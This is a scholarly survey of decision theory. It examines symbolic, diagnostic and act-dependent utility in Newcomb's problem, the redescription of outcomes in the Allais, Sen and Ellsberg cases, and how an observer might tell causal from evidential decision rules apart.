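Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility*, defends the separation by going back to how theorists construct utilities. In a 1926 essay, Frank Ramsey showed how to infer a person's utilities from their choices among gambles. The method has to start with an *ethically neutral* proposition, one the person doesn't care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. If someone prefers one prize to another but doesn't mind which prize goes with heads and which with tails, their credence in heads is one half, and the coin can then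 be used to measure how much they value other things. A bet on a friend's recovery would not work, because the person cares about the recovery as well as the prize.

Cooper compares symbolic utility to propositions that are not neutral. Since theorists must recognize such propositions before they can construct expected utility, he argues that symbolic utility belongs to the foundations of expected utility and does not reduce to it. He concludes that decision value should replace expected utility as the central idea in normative decision theory. Expected utility would remain an adequate approximation when nothing symbolic is at stake.

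Ramsey's method requires neutral gambles to set up the scale, but a theorist can then use the scale to measure things the person does care about, including a friend's recovery. In the same way, an observer can ask how much money Carl would give up to take one box. Barron, who with Cooper had earlier answered Christensen, acknowledges that the strongest objection to a separate term is of this kind. Many decision theorists think utilities only describe how a person chooses, so they can quantify symbolic utility only by finding out what the person would trade for it. A psychologist who thinks symbolic connections exist in people's minds has a reason to track them separately, but an observer who has only a record of choices can do as well with an act-dependent V(A, K), provided that it may change with the alternatives.

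### What the act reveals about the agent

People may also choose an act because of what they would learn about themselves by choosing it. The economists Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec call the pleasure or pain of learning this *diagnostic utility*, and distinguish it from the utility of the act's effects. They assume that people don't fully know their own characters and have to infer them partly from their own behavior, much as they would with anyone else. Someone might give money to a beggar partly so she can think of herself as generous.

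In a simplified form, the diagnostic utility of an act is

D(A) = Σ P(θ | A) · W(θ)

where θ stands for the traits the agent might have and W(θ) is how much the agent would enjoy being sure of having each one. Suppose that a player in the prisoner's dilemma would pay $5,000 to be sure that she is trustworthy, and would enjoy a partial belief in proportion. If cooperating would raise her credence in this to 0.8 and defecting would lower it to 0.2, the diagnostic utilities are 4,000 and 1,000. The difference of 3,000 is worth more to her than the $1,000 she gives up, so she cooperates. *Causality and Self-Signaling in Economic Games* suggests that real players may include the value of such signals in their calculations, which would make some seemingly irrational choices sensible.

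If the player were already certain that she was trustworthy, she would learn nothing from cooperating and would defect. A player with a warm glow would still cooperate, because she enjoys the act whether or not she learns anything from it.

The formula for diagnostic utility uses probabilities conditional on the act, as EDT does. A CDT agent can still count diagnostic utility, because acting causes the belief and the belief causes the pleasure. Unlike a CDT agent, an EDT agent also gives weight to how good it would be to have the trait that the act indicates.

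*A Response to Prelec* discusses a Calvinist considering a single pleasant sin. Calvinists believe that God has already settled who will be saved, so the sin can't change the Calvinist's fate, but it may be a sign of damnation. The sin has positive outcome utility and negative diagnostic utility. A Calvinist who follows EDT might abstain because damnation would be so bad. One who follows CDT would abstain only if the sin had bad effects, such as years spent believing that hell was coming.

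The same work considers a former smoker who is tempted by just one cigarette. Nozick discussed similar temptations as cases of symbolic utility. He thought a person could make one snack stand for all the later ones by adopting a rule such as never eating between meals. Barron finds this ambiguous, because the person may avoid the snack as evidence of more snacks to come or may not want to be someone who breaks the rule. For the smoker, only the second motive would remain if cigarettes were going off sale tomorrow, because smoking one today would still break the rule but would no longer be a sign of many more.

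In Newcomb's problem, the act is news about money as well as character. Imagine a CDT agent that enjoys expecting to be rich during the time between choosing and opening the box. If each dollar it expects adds λ to its utility, its score for an act is the CDT score plus λ times the EDT score. This is Nozick's formula without the symbolic term. The agent takes one box when

λ · 979,000 > 1,000

so the pleasure of expecting a dollar has to be worth only slightly more than a tenth of a cent.

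Unlike Carl, this agent would respond to a change in the predictor's accuracy. With λ = 0.01, it takes one box only if the accuracy is above about 0.55. Edith's threshold is similar but lower, at 0.5005. A simpler way to distinguish the two is to suppose that the box had to be opened immediately. This agent would then have no time to enjoy the expectation and would take both boxes, while Edith would still take one.

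### Valuing a way of deciding

Dora and Ben both follow CDT, and both take two boxes. Ben cares only about money. Dora also takes pride in reasoning by dominance, which is worth $2,000,000 to her. Her pride doesn't explain her choice, because once she has reasoned by dominance, she has that satisfaction whichever act she takes. It adds the same amount to the scores of both acts, so their ranking doesn't change.

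Dora might instead value *acting on* dominance reasoning. Then she would get a bonus only for taking the dominant act. If she decides which act is dominant by the money alone, two-boxing is dominant and gets the bonus. If she also counts the bonus, there are two consistent answers, because a bonus of $2,000 would make either act dominant. Nozick made the related objection that counting an agent's reasons for an act among its consequences alters the act, which may alter the reasons for it, and so on.

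A value placed on the reasoning alone can still affect other choices. Nozick imagined pills that turn people into consistent followers of a particular decision theory. Suppose someone offers Dora and Ben an EDT pill before the predictor examines them. Taking it would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing, so under CDT it is worth $990,000, compared with $11,000 for staying as they are. Ben takes the pill, but Dora refuses because she would lose something worth $2,000,000 to her to gain $979,000.

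In *Timeless Decision Theory*, which proposes an alternative to both CDT and EDT, Yudkowsky (2010) describes an agent much like Dora. Yudkowsky calls agents *reflectively consistent* if they would not prefer another way of deciding to their own. Ben fails this test when he expects to meet Newcomb's problem. Dora passes it, but "only trivially so", because any way of deciding would pass if the agent valued using it enough.

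Dora's pride might seem to make her decision rule unnecessary, as if following CDT were just another thing she wanted. A smaller value shows why it doesn't. Suppose that reasoning by dominance is worth only $5,000 to an agent, and that the predictor has already filled or not filled the opaque box. The agent now chooses how to reason, knowing that dominance reasoning will lead to two boxes and evidential reasoning to one. If the choice of method is as strong a sign of the prediction as the choice of boxes, the scores are:

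| | CDT score | EDT score |
|---|---|---|
| Reason by dominance, take both boxes | 506,000 | 16,000 |
| Reason evidentially, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 |

An agent that makes this choice by CDT will reason by dominance, while one that makes it by EDT will reason evidentially, even though both value dominance reasoning equally. The agent therefore still needs a rule to weigh the $5,000 against everything else. If the value were above $979,000, both rules would favor reasoning by dominance, and an observer could not tell from this choice which rule the agent used.

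An agent could value the higher rule too, but then it would need a way to weigh that value. Schmidtz and Wright raise a version of this problem when they ask what reasoning could lead someone to adopt a principle of decision. At some point the agent must decide in a certain way without having chosen to decide that way. An agent can also follow a rule without valuing it. Yudkowsky mentions an agent that always takes the alphabetically first option. If it had to choose a decision theory, it would choose "alphabetical", but only because of the spelling.

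### Payoffs that depend only on the decision

Yudkowsky uses such agents to explain what makes a comparison between decision theories fair. An alphabetizer would do very well if someone paid a million dollars to everyone who chose alphabetically, but this would not show that it was good at making decisions. He therefore considers only *decision-determined* problems, in which the payoffs may depend on what the agent decides, or is going to decide, but on nothing else about the agent, such as its genes, name or method of reasoning.

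Newcomb's problem usually meets this condition. The agent's decision matters twice, once when the predictor forecasts it and again when the agent takes the boxes. Causal theorists complain that the predictor rewards irrationality, but Yudkowsky replies that it rewards one-boxing regardless of the agent's reason for doing it. He accepts that CDT does best on a narrower class of problems, in which payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. Newcomb's problem is outside that class because the predictor responds to a decision the agent has not yet made.

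Nozick's original version is not decision-determined. In a footnote, he specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin. Two people who both take one box could then have different prospects because one thought about it and the other flipped a coin. Neal's story fails to be decision-determined in a different way, because its predictor checks only whether the contestant is a graduate student in philosophy.

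Dora violates it even apart from the predictor's influence. Suppose she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. She has $1,000 however she reached her decision. But the result is worth 2,001,000 to her if she reasoned by dominance, and only 1,000 if she flipped a coin. Her utility therefore depends on how she reached her decision, even though the money doesn't. As a result, a rule that would earn her far more money could still leave her worse off by her own standards.

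Restricting the predictor is therefore not enough. Yudkowsky also has to assume that agents place no value on a method of reasoning apart from its results. To make this assumption easier to accept, he suggests imagining that the opaque box may hold a cure for one's daughter's cancer. Diagnostic utility can cause the same difficulty, because the value of cooperating can depend partly on how a player came to do it. A player who cooperates only after calculating that it would make her feel trustworthy may not learn much about whether she is trustworthy.

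Carl's bonus causes no such difficulty if it is a warm glow. He gets his $2,000 for taking one box, whether he thought about it or flipped a coin. Both his money and his utility therefore depend only on what he decides, so his case satisfies the assumption that rules out Dora's.

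## What may count as part of an outcome

Carl's utility is act-dependent only if an outcome is a sum of money. A theorist could instead treat "$1,000,000, obtained by taking one box" as a different outcome from $1,000,000 obtained another way. Carl's $2,000 would then be part of the value of some outcomes, and his utility would be outcome-only. Any other act-dependent utility could become outcome-only in the same way, so requiring utilities to be outcome-only excludes none of them until someone decides what an outcome may include.

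The requirement is also weak in a single problem, even if outcomes are only sums of money. The four cells of Newcomb's problem contain four different sums, so an observer can treat any utilities for them as depending only on money. Carl gives a utility of 2,000 to leaving with nothing after one-boxing, and 1,000 to leaving with $1,000 after two-boxing. If these utilities depended only on money, he would prefer nothing to $1,000. An observer could check this by offering him $1,000 with no boxes involved. If he accepts, he values money in the usual way, and a CDT agent who does so needs some further reason to take one box.

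### Savage's outcomes and Jeffrey's propositions

Savage kept states, outcomes and acts separate and counted every function from states to outcomes as an act, as Ahmed explains in a review of *Risk and Rationality*. Some of these functions, called *constant acts*, give the same outcome in every state. An example is receiving $1,000,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty. Constant acts let a theorist compare outcomes by asking which one the agent would rather have for certain.

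A constant act is easy to imagine when outcomes are sums of money, because someone could promise to pay the million in either state. It is much harder to imagine when the outcome also includes the act. Newcomb's problem then has four outcomes and two states, so Savage's theory would include 4 × 4 = 16 acts. In eight of them, the agent would take one box in one state and both boxes in the other, although it cannot see which state it is in.

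The constant acts are not among those eight, but they have a problem of their own. Suppose the outcome is "$1,000,000, obtained by one-boxing in Newcomb's problem". A constant act would have to produce it even if the opaque box were empty. A sponsor could promise to make up the missing million, but one-boxing with a guarantee is a different act from one-boxing without one, so it would have a different outcome. Pettigrew (2014), in *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, makes the general point that an outcome that includes a particular act cannot result from any other act. A constant act therefore cannot produce an outcome that includes a risky act.

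This is less of a problem if the outcome includes only the type of act, as in "$1,000,000, after taking one box". An observer could then offer Carl many one-box choices, some with guaranteed sums, and measure what each result is worth to him. The eight mixed acts would still be impossible.

Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, does without constant acts because it has only one kind of object, the proposition. "I take one box", "the opaque box is full" and "I take one box and get a million" are all propositions that an agent can believe to some degree and want to some degree. If two propositions α and β cannot both be true, the theory values their disjunction at

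V(α or β) = [P(α) · V(α) + P(β) · V(β)] / [P(α) + P(β)]

An agent can take one box when the opaque box is full or when it is empty. If the agent has a credence of 0.5 that it will take one box, its credences in these two possibilities are 0.495 and 0.005. With money as utility, one-boxing is worth (0.495 × 1,000,000 + 0.005 × 0)/0.5 = 990,000, which is its EDT score. With Carl's utilities, it would be worth 992,000.

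Jeffrey's agent can therefore value an act without any special treatment of outcomes. An agent that ranks its acts by V follows EDT, but one can accept Jeffrey's theory of value without ranking acts that way. Lewis used the theory to define outcomes, as Schwarz notes in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, but still weighted those outcomes causally.

*Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) points out some drawbacks of using propositions for everything. Ethan Bolker, who proved the theory's main theorem, acknowledged that it blurs "the often useful distinction among acts, consequences and events". Under his axioms, every proposition the agent ranks has a credence above zero, so an agent that was certain to take both boxes could not rank one-boxing. Savage's theorem, on its usual reading, also determines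 P uniquely, but Bolker's does so only if V is unbounded in both directions or the theorist adds assumptions about the agent's beliefs.

### Cake and tea

Theorists often add detail to outcomes to defend an axiom against a counterexample. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine two cases from the economist Amartya Sen. In one, a guest chooses a piece of cake before another person does. The pieces are x, y and z, in increasing order of size. She takes y when all three are on the plate, but x when only x and y are.

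Her choices violate the *contraction condition*, under which someone who chooses an option from a menu must also choose it from any smaller menu that includes it. She chose y when all three pieces were there, so removing z should not make her switch to x. But she has a sensible reason to switch, since it would be rude to take the largest piece.

A theorist can remove the violation by counting what the chooser leaves for the other person as part of each option. With two pieces, her options are "x for me and y for the other person" and the reverse. With three pieces, taking y becomes "y for me and a choice of x or z for the other person". The two menus then share no options, so the contraction condition does not apply to them.

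Another redescription labels the pieces by rank, so the guest chooses the next-to-largest piece both times. Taken literally, these labels make the smaller menu, {next-to-largest, largest}, part of the larger one, {smallest, next-to-largest, largest}. The condition therefore applies, and the guest obeys it, but only because the labels leave out how much cake she gets. Baccelli and Mongin think instead that the condition fails to apply here too.

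In Sen's other case, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea when the only alternative is not to go. If the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays away, because the offer of cocaine gives her information about her host. A theorist can remove the violation by treating "tea, when only tea is on offer" and "tea, when cocaine is also on offer" as different outcomes.

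Carl's bonus could also depend on the menu, like the symbolic values Nozick described. If the bonus comes from exercising restraint by taking one box, he doesn't get it when the clear box is empty, because he has nothing to resist.

### Allais's choices

The French economist Maurice Allais proposed a more serious challenge to expected utility theory in 1953. He intended it as an argument about how a rational person may choose, as Mongin (2019) emphasizes in *The Allais paradox*, although later researchers mostly treated it as a prediction about how people do choose. A common version uses an urn with 100 numbered balls. The prizes are in millions of francs:

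| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Near-certainty | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 11% chance | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% chance | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to prefer certainty to near-certainty, because a sure fortune is worth protecting, and also to prefer the 10% chance to the 11% chance, because the odds are nearly equal and the prize is much bigger. No utility function for money allows both. Certainty has a higher expected utility than near-certainty only if

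0.11 · u(100) > 0.10 · u(500) + 0.01 · u(0)

and the 10% chance has a higher expected utility than the 11% chance only if the inequality goes the other way.

The choices also violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, replacing that outcome with another shared outcome should not reverse the agent's preference between the acts. Certainty and near-certainty both pay 100 on balls 12–100. Changing this to 0 in both rows produces the other two lotteries.

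A theorist can remove the violation by saying that drawing ball 11 has a different outcome in the two gambles. Someone who gave up a sure 100 million gets "nothing, with regret". Someone who took the 10% chance expected to win nothing anyway, so she just gets "nothing". Suppose the utilities of 0, 100 million and 500 million are 0, 1 and 1.2. The 10% chance then has an expected utility of 0.12, and the 11% chance has an expected utility of 0.11. Without regret, near-certainty would have an expected utility of 1.01, slightly more than certainty's 1. If "nothing, with regret" has a utility of −2, the expected utility of near-certainty is only 0.99, and Allais's choices maximize expected utility.

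### Limits on redescription

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described this solution in 1968 and complained that under it "no longer is zero the same as zero". If theorists may always divide an outcome in two, they can make any choices satisfy the axioms.

The philosopher John Broome illustrated the danger with a man called Maurice, whose case Mamou (2018) discusses in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home, so his preferences go in a circle. He explains that staying home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. Counting these as two ways of staying home makes his preferences consistent, with one ranked above Rome and the other below mountaineering. But a theorist could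 remove any circle in this way, and the axiom against circular preferences would then exclude nothing.

Broome proposed that theorists should distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also considered allowing any distinction but requiring the agent to be indifferent between outcomes when their difference is no reason for a preference. Either way, someone has to judge which preferences are rational. Followers of David Hume would rather avoid this, because they think people may rationally prefer anything to anything else as long as their preferences are consistent. Broome concluded that their position cannot be maintained, because any preferences can be made consistent if outcomes can be redescribed without limit.

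James Dreier, who wanted to defend the Humean view, suggested looking at what the agent cares about. A theorist can always invent a preference that would make Maurice consistent, but Maurice may not have it. He may just not have noticed that his preferences were circular. Dreier would ask him to imagine choosing between going mountaineering and turning down Rome to stay home. If he would rather stay home, it matters to him which trip he turns down, and his original preferences may be rational.

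Nobody could offer Maurice that choice, since he can't turn down Rome when Rome isn't one of the options. Mamou also objects that the question may pick out the wrong feature. A woman he calls Mauricette has the same circular preferences, but hers arise because she loves Rome except when she could have stayed home, which makes her homesick there. She would fail a test about staying home even though her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Testing every possible feature would avoid this mistake but would require a long list of imaginary choices.

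Philip Pettit proposes distinguishing outcomes when they differ in properties that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin think this is much the same as asking about actual preferences, which they consider the best of the three approaches, though not an easy one to apply. Someone might avoid near-certainty because she fears regret and still not think of winning nothing as two different outcomes. When the reason is obvious, as in the tea case, they would let a theorist infer it from the choices.

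### Applying Broome's rule to the boxes

Under Broome's rule, Carl's bonus can be part of the outcome if it is rational to prefer $1,000,000 after taking one box to $1,000,000 after taking both. If he enjoys leaving the clear box behind, this preference seems rational, since one way of getting the million is more pleasant than the other. But if he has no reason for the preference, the two count as the same outcome under the rule, and Carl cannot cite his bonus to justify giving up $1,000.

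The rule does not limit the size of a bonus. If it is rational to prefer one outcome to another, a theorist may distinguish them, whether the agent values the difference at $2,000 or at $980,000. But the bonus that matches Edith's scores depends on the problem. To use it, the theorist would have to distinguish getting a million by taking one box when the predictor's accuracy is 0.99 from getting a million the same way when it is 0.6, and it would have to be rational to prefer the first.

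The obvious reason for such a preference is that one-boxing is better news when the predictor is more accurate. Causal theorists reject that reason, and evidential theorists don't need to add it to the outcome. A person might instead enjoy looking forward to the money, but this would match Edith's scores even approximately only if expecting a dollar were worth about as much as having one.

Dreier's approach is easier to use with Carl than with Maurice. Suppose the clear box is empty and a coin toss determines whether the opaque box is full. Both acts then pay the same in each state, and neither is evidence about the million. Edith would be indifferent. Carl would pay up to $2,000 to take one box, if his bonus does not depend on having something to refuse. Paying would show that he has this preference, but not whether he ought to have it.

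### Three charges against redescription

Baccelli and Mongin think that rules like Broome's overlook the three main faults of redescription. First, it is often trivial, because the axiom is saved only by no longer applying to the case. A good defense would use the axiom to derive the puzzling choices. Second, it is incomplete, because theorists add feelings such as regret to one outcome and forget the other outcomes. Third, it is not connected to established theories of the same feelings. Baccelli and Mongin therefore use those theories to develop each redescription and see whether it still works.

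Sen's cases can be handled moderately well. In Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura's theory, a social norm forbids certain options on each menu, and the contraction condition can be restated to cover only permitted options. Since politeness forbids taking y when only x and y are available, the restated condition doesn't apply to the guest's choices. For the tea case, Bossert treats accepting the invitation as a set of possible outcomes, because the guest doesn't know whether her host keeps cocaine. The offer of cocaine removes one of these possibilities, so the options have changed and the condition again doesn't apply. Both treatments are complete and belong to a wider theory, but Baccelli and Mongin find them trivial.

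They judge the redescription of Allais's problem more harshly. It adds regret only to ball 11, but a person who chose certainty could also regret it if one of balls 1–10 were drawn, since she would have missed 500 million. In a standard theory of regret, the agent chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regrets are u(500) − u(100) for certainty and u(100) − u(0) for near-certainty. The 11% chance has the same largest regret as certainty, and the 10% chance has the same as near-certainty. The agent therefore obeys the sure-thing principle and does not make Allais's choices.

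Disappointment instead depends on how the prize compares with what the same lottery could have paid. In a theory by David Bell, the agent loses utility when the prize is below the lottery's average payout. That average is 139 million for near-certainty and 50 million for the 10% chance, so winning nothing is more disappointing after near-certainty. Baccelli and Mongin say that, once disappointment is counted, an agent who looks only at the worst case would make Allais's choices. This seems mistaken, because winning nothing is less disappointing after the 11% chance than after the 10% chance.

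Taking expected values produces the choices. Let the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million be 0, 1 and 1.5, and let the loss from disappointment be 0.01 times the square root of the shortfall in millions. The certain option then scores 1 and the nearly certain one 0.983, while the 10% chance scores 0.086 and the 11% chance 0.080. But if outcomes are sums of money, this agent violates the sure-thing principle. A defender could save the principle by including the disappointment in the outcome, but would then face the charge of triviality again.

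Mongin and Baccelli also argue from a version in which the lotteries are drawn in two stages. Near-certainty and the 10% chance each give an 11% chance of entering a second lottery, which pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. They differ only in what happens if the agent does not enter it. Once she has entered, that difference is in the past, and winning nothing should disappoint her equally in both cases. Expected utility theory treats the two-stage and one-stage versions as equivalent, so a defender of the theory cannot reject the argument by treating them differently. The argument assumes, however, that people stop caring about what they might have won earlier, and someone who had just turned down a sure fortune might still care.

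Baccelli and Mongin are most favorable to a redescription of the Ellsberg paradox. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. Daniel Ellsberg thought it reasonable to bet on red rather than black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". This makes red seem more likely than black in one choice and less likely in the other. One solution treats the colors of the two unknown balls as a separate uncertainty. The agent works out the chance of winning for each possible combination, transforms that chance, and averages the results. With square roots and equal credence in the four combinations, the scores are:

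| Bet | Two black | Black, yellow | Yellow, black | Two yellow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.493 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.803 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 |

These scores yield Ellsberg's choices, so the theory explains them instead of merely permitting them. But it does this by changing the states and the decision rule, while the outcomes remain ordinary sums of money.

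Carl's bonus is easier to defend than the Allais redescription. It makes one-boxing dominant, so his choice follows from his utilities rather than merely being compatible with them. It is also complete if he gets it whenever he takes one box, and economists already have a theory of warm glow. A bonus of (2q − 1)M is harder to defend, because EDT is the only established theory that yields that formula. As with Ellsberg's choices, a different decision rule explains Edith's behavior more simply than different values do.

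### Risk as part of the outcome

Lara Buchak and Richard Pettigrew have debated whether a change of rule can always become a change in utility. Under Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*, agents may give more weight to the worse results of a gamble than their probabilities would justify. For three outcomes in order from worst to best, the score is

u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) · (u₃ − u₂)

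where r is a function that describes the agent's attitude to risk. In an example from Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, r(p) = p², the utilities are 3, 5 and 6, and the probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The gamble scores 3 + 0.49 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 = 4.14, compared with an ordinary expected utility of 4.8.

The three outcomes receive weights of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.16 in this sum. Pettigrew divides each weight by the outcome's probability, which gives factors of 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4, and multiplies each utility by its factor. The new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their ordinary expected value is 4.14. The same reweighting turned EDT scores into CDT scores. The utilities now belong to pairs of an outcome and an act, because the same prize would have a different factor in another gamble.

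Buchak had argued that redescriptions of this kind must fail in one of two ways. If a theorist may assign any utilities to the pairs, they can fit any preferences with any credences, and observing one choice doesn't help predict the next. If a formula fixes the utilities, it may give inconsistent answers. For example, the factors depend on how the outcomes are ordered, but the order of equally good outcomes is arbitrary. In one of her cases, two such outcomes have factors of 1.2 and 0.9 in one order and 1.0 and 1.3 in the other. Pettigrew avoids this by grouping equally good outcomes, so that both get 1.1. He also requires the utility of every pair to follow from the utility of receiving the same prize for certain. The agent's preferences then fix its credences uniquely and its utilities up to a choice of scale for the sure prizes.

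Buchak accepts that this answers her original objection, but she raises another. Subtracting the same number from all the original utilities makes no difference to the agent's preferences. It does change how Pettigrew's utilities rank the pairs:

| | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recast from 3, 5, 6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Recast from 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Recast from −2, 0, 1 | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

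The best prize comes last in the top row, second in the middle row and first in the bottom row. If there is a fact about which pair the agent prefers, these utilities cannot represent it. The reweighted utility in Newcomb's problem has the same defect because it also depends on the zero point. Act bonuses avoid this defect because adding a constant to every utility leaves the difference between the EDT and CDT scores unchanged.

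Buchak also objects that decision theory is about choosing means to ends, so utility should depend only on the ends. Pettigrew answers with an example from Bernard Williams. A person can reasonably think a prisoner's death worse if they fire the shot than if someone else does, even though the prisoner dies either way. Pettigrew sees no reason to limit this to moral choices, a restriction that would exclude Carl's bonus, since taking one box harms nobody. In both kinds of choice, the agent starts with the value of a result in a standard case and adjusts it for the act. For Carl, the standard case could be a million dollars received without any boxes, and the adjustment is $2,000.

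### Unlimited outcomes or limited utilities

Schwarz thinks much of this disagreement is about words. Economists want to predict behavior, so they define utility on goods such as money. Philosophers want a general account of how to pursue one's goals given one's beliefs, and they let utility represent everything the agent cares about. Any behavior then fits the theory, because someone's only aim could be to behave in exactly that way. Schwarz thinks this is correct, because such a person would be acting sensibly given that aim.

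Schwarz therefore rejects Broome's rule. Suppose that rationality requires indifference between two outcomes, but someone prefers one of them and will pay to get it. Broome's rule would treat the outcomes as the same and conclude that she fails to maximize expected utility. Schwarz replies that she acts exactly as she should given her desires, and that the desires are at fault. If Carl likes taking one box for no reason, Schwarz would likewise count the bonus as part of Carl's utility and criticize the preference, if anything. In *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, Schwarz also raises a problem for this liberal view by imagining someone whose only basic desire is not to maximize expected utility. If she knows this about herself, all her options arguably have the same expected utility, so she maximizes it whatever she does and can never get what she wants.

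For a theory that has to predict choices, Schwarz would keep the expected utility formula and restrict the utility function, as Pettigrew does. Mongin and Baccelli consider it "utterly unpractical" to build a theory of regret this way, and Schwarz allows that they may be right. An observer of Newcomb's problem also has to predict choices, but with two expected utility formulas to consider. An observer who restricted utility to money would exclude Carl's bonus and count his one-boxing as evidence for EDT, even though Carl follows CDT. Allowing a fixed bonus for each type of act would include Carl's bonus but still exclude one that changes with the predictor's accuracy.

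## Restrictions on utility that let an observer recover the decision rule

What an observer can learn from Carl's choice depends on which utilities the observer considers. Some restrictions on those utilities allow for Carl's bonus and still let the observer identify his decision rule, as long as the observer can vary the predictor's accuracy and the amounts in the boxes.

### Utility that depends only on money

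If utility depends only on the final sum and more money is always better, two-boxing dominates, so an agent that takes one box does not follow CDT. The observer can conclude this however accurate the predictor is, and without knowing anything more about the utility function.

Two-boxing is less informative. An EDT agent takes one box when

q · u(M) + (1 − q) · u(0) > (1 − q) · u(M + T) + q · u(T)

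which means that the accuracy must be above

q* = [u(M + T) − u(0)] / [u(M + T) − u(0) + u(M) − u(T)]

If every dollar has the same value, q* is 0.5005. But consider an agent that mostly wants to avoid going home with nothing:

| Sum | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 1 |

Under EDT, one-boxing has an expected utility of 0.999q and two-boxing has an expected utility of 1 − 0.05q, where q is the predictor's accuracy, so this agent takes one box only if q is above about 0.953. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, the agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would.

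An observer could discover these unusual utilities by offering ordinary gambles. The agent would be indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 95 percent chance of $1,001,000, and the observer could calculate q* from a few such answers. The observer could also raise the predictor's accuracy. Since u(M) is greater than u(T), q* is always below 1, so every EDT agent with a utility of this kind takes one box if the predictor is accurate enough, while a CDT agent still takes both.

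However, very high accuracy may change what the agent believes about causes. Neal considers a predictor that sorts people into two groups. In the first, which contains 80 percent of the population, 5 percent take one box. In the second, 55 percent do. The predictor can be at most 0.77 accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers, which is too low to make the agent in the table take one box. More detailed groups would allow better forecasts, but Neal argues that an accuracy such as 0.9999 would require simulating the person's thoughts. A CDT agent that may itself be the simulation then has a causal reason to take one box. If it thinks both possibilities are equally likely and cares about the person's money either way, one-boxing gains it $499,500 on average. At such accuracies, one-boxing is therefore no longer evidence against CDT.

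The observer can avoid this difficulty by putting less money in the clear box. Suppose it holds $1 and a dollar has a utility of 0.01 for the agent in the table. Then q* falls to about 0.503, and the agent will take one box if it follows EDT and the predictor is modestly accurate. A CDT agent that cares only about money will still take both boxes for the extra dollar. But with so little at stake, the assumption that only money matters is much less plausible, because a CDT agent would take one box if it valued doing so at slightly more than a dollar.

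Neal discusses a 1992 experiment with stakes about this small. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky offered 40 people a box with 20 points and another that might contain 250. They said that a computer program had predicted each person's choice, and that 92 percent of those who took only the second box had found the points there, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. There was no such program. Sixty-five percent took one box. If those who did cared only about points, none of them followed CDT. But Neal estimates the stakes at around a dollar, and if 250 points were worth a dollar, the 20 points they gave up were worth eight cents. Neal suspects that participants may have cared about other things.

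### A fixed bonus for taking one box

Now let the agent have an act bonus like Carl's. Let b be the number of dollars by which it prefers taking one box to taking both, apart from the money it receives, and assume that b never changes and that every dollar has the same value. A CDT agent takes one box when b is greater than T. An EDT agent takes one box when b + (2q − 1)M is greater than T. If T* is the amount in the clear box at which the agent switches from one box to two, both cases fit the formula

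T* = b + λ(2q − 1)M

where λ is 0 for CDT and 1 for EDT. A value in between describes an agent that mixes the two scores, so λ resembles the evidential weight in Nozick's decision value.

Compare a CDT agent that has a bonus of $5,000 with an EDT agent that has none. The opaque box may hold a million dollars, as usual:

| | Accuracy 0.5, $1,000 in clear box | Accuracy 0.99, $1,000 in clear box | Accuracy 0.99, $10,000 in clear box |
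|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with bonus | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| EDT without bonus | Both boxes | One box | One box |

The agents agree in the standard problem and disagree in the other two. When the predictor's accuracy is 0.5, they differ as Carl and Edith would. When the clear box holds $10,000, the CDT agent's enjoyment is no longer worth giving up that money.

An observer who does not know b can find both b and λ by measuring T* twice. At an accuracy of 0.5, the second term disappears and T* equals b. For any two accuracies q₁ and q₂ with the same prize,

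λ = [T*(q₁) − T*(q₂)] / [2(q₁ − q₂)M]

The measurements can be rough because M is so large. If the agent switches somewhere between $4,000 and $6,000 both at an accuracy of 0.5 and at 0.99, then λ is within about 0.002 of zero. Changing the prize at a fixed accuracy also works, unless the accuracy is 0.5.

Repeated choices raise another difficulty, because an agent that expects to meet the predictor again may take one box now to influence later forecasts. This reason is causal, so a CDT agent would accept it. Neal therefore says that nobody should take part in Newcomb's problem more than once. An observer could instead ask the agent to commit to a choice for each of many possible problems, and then run only one, picked at random.

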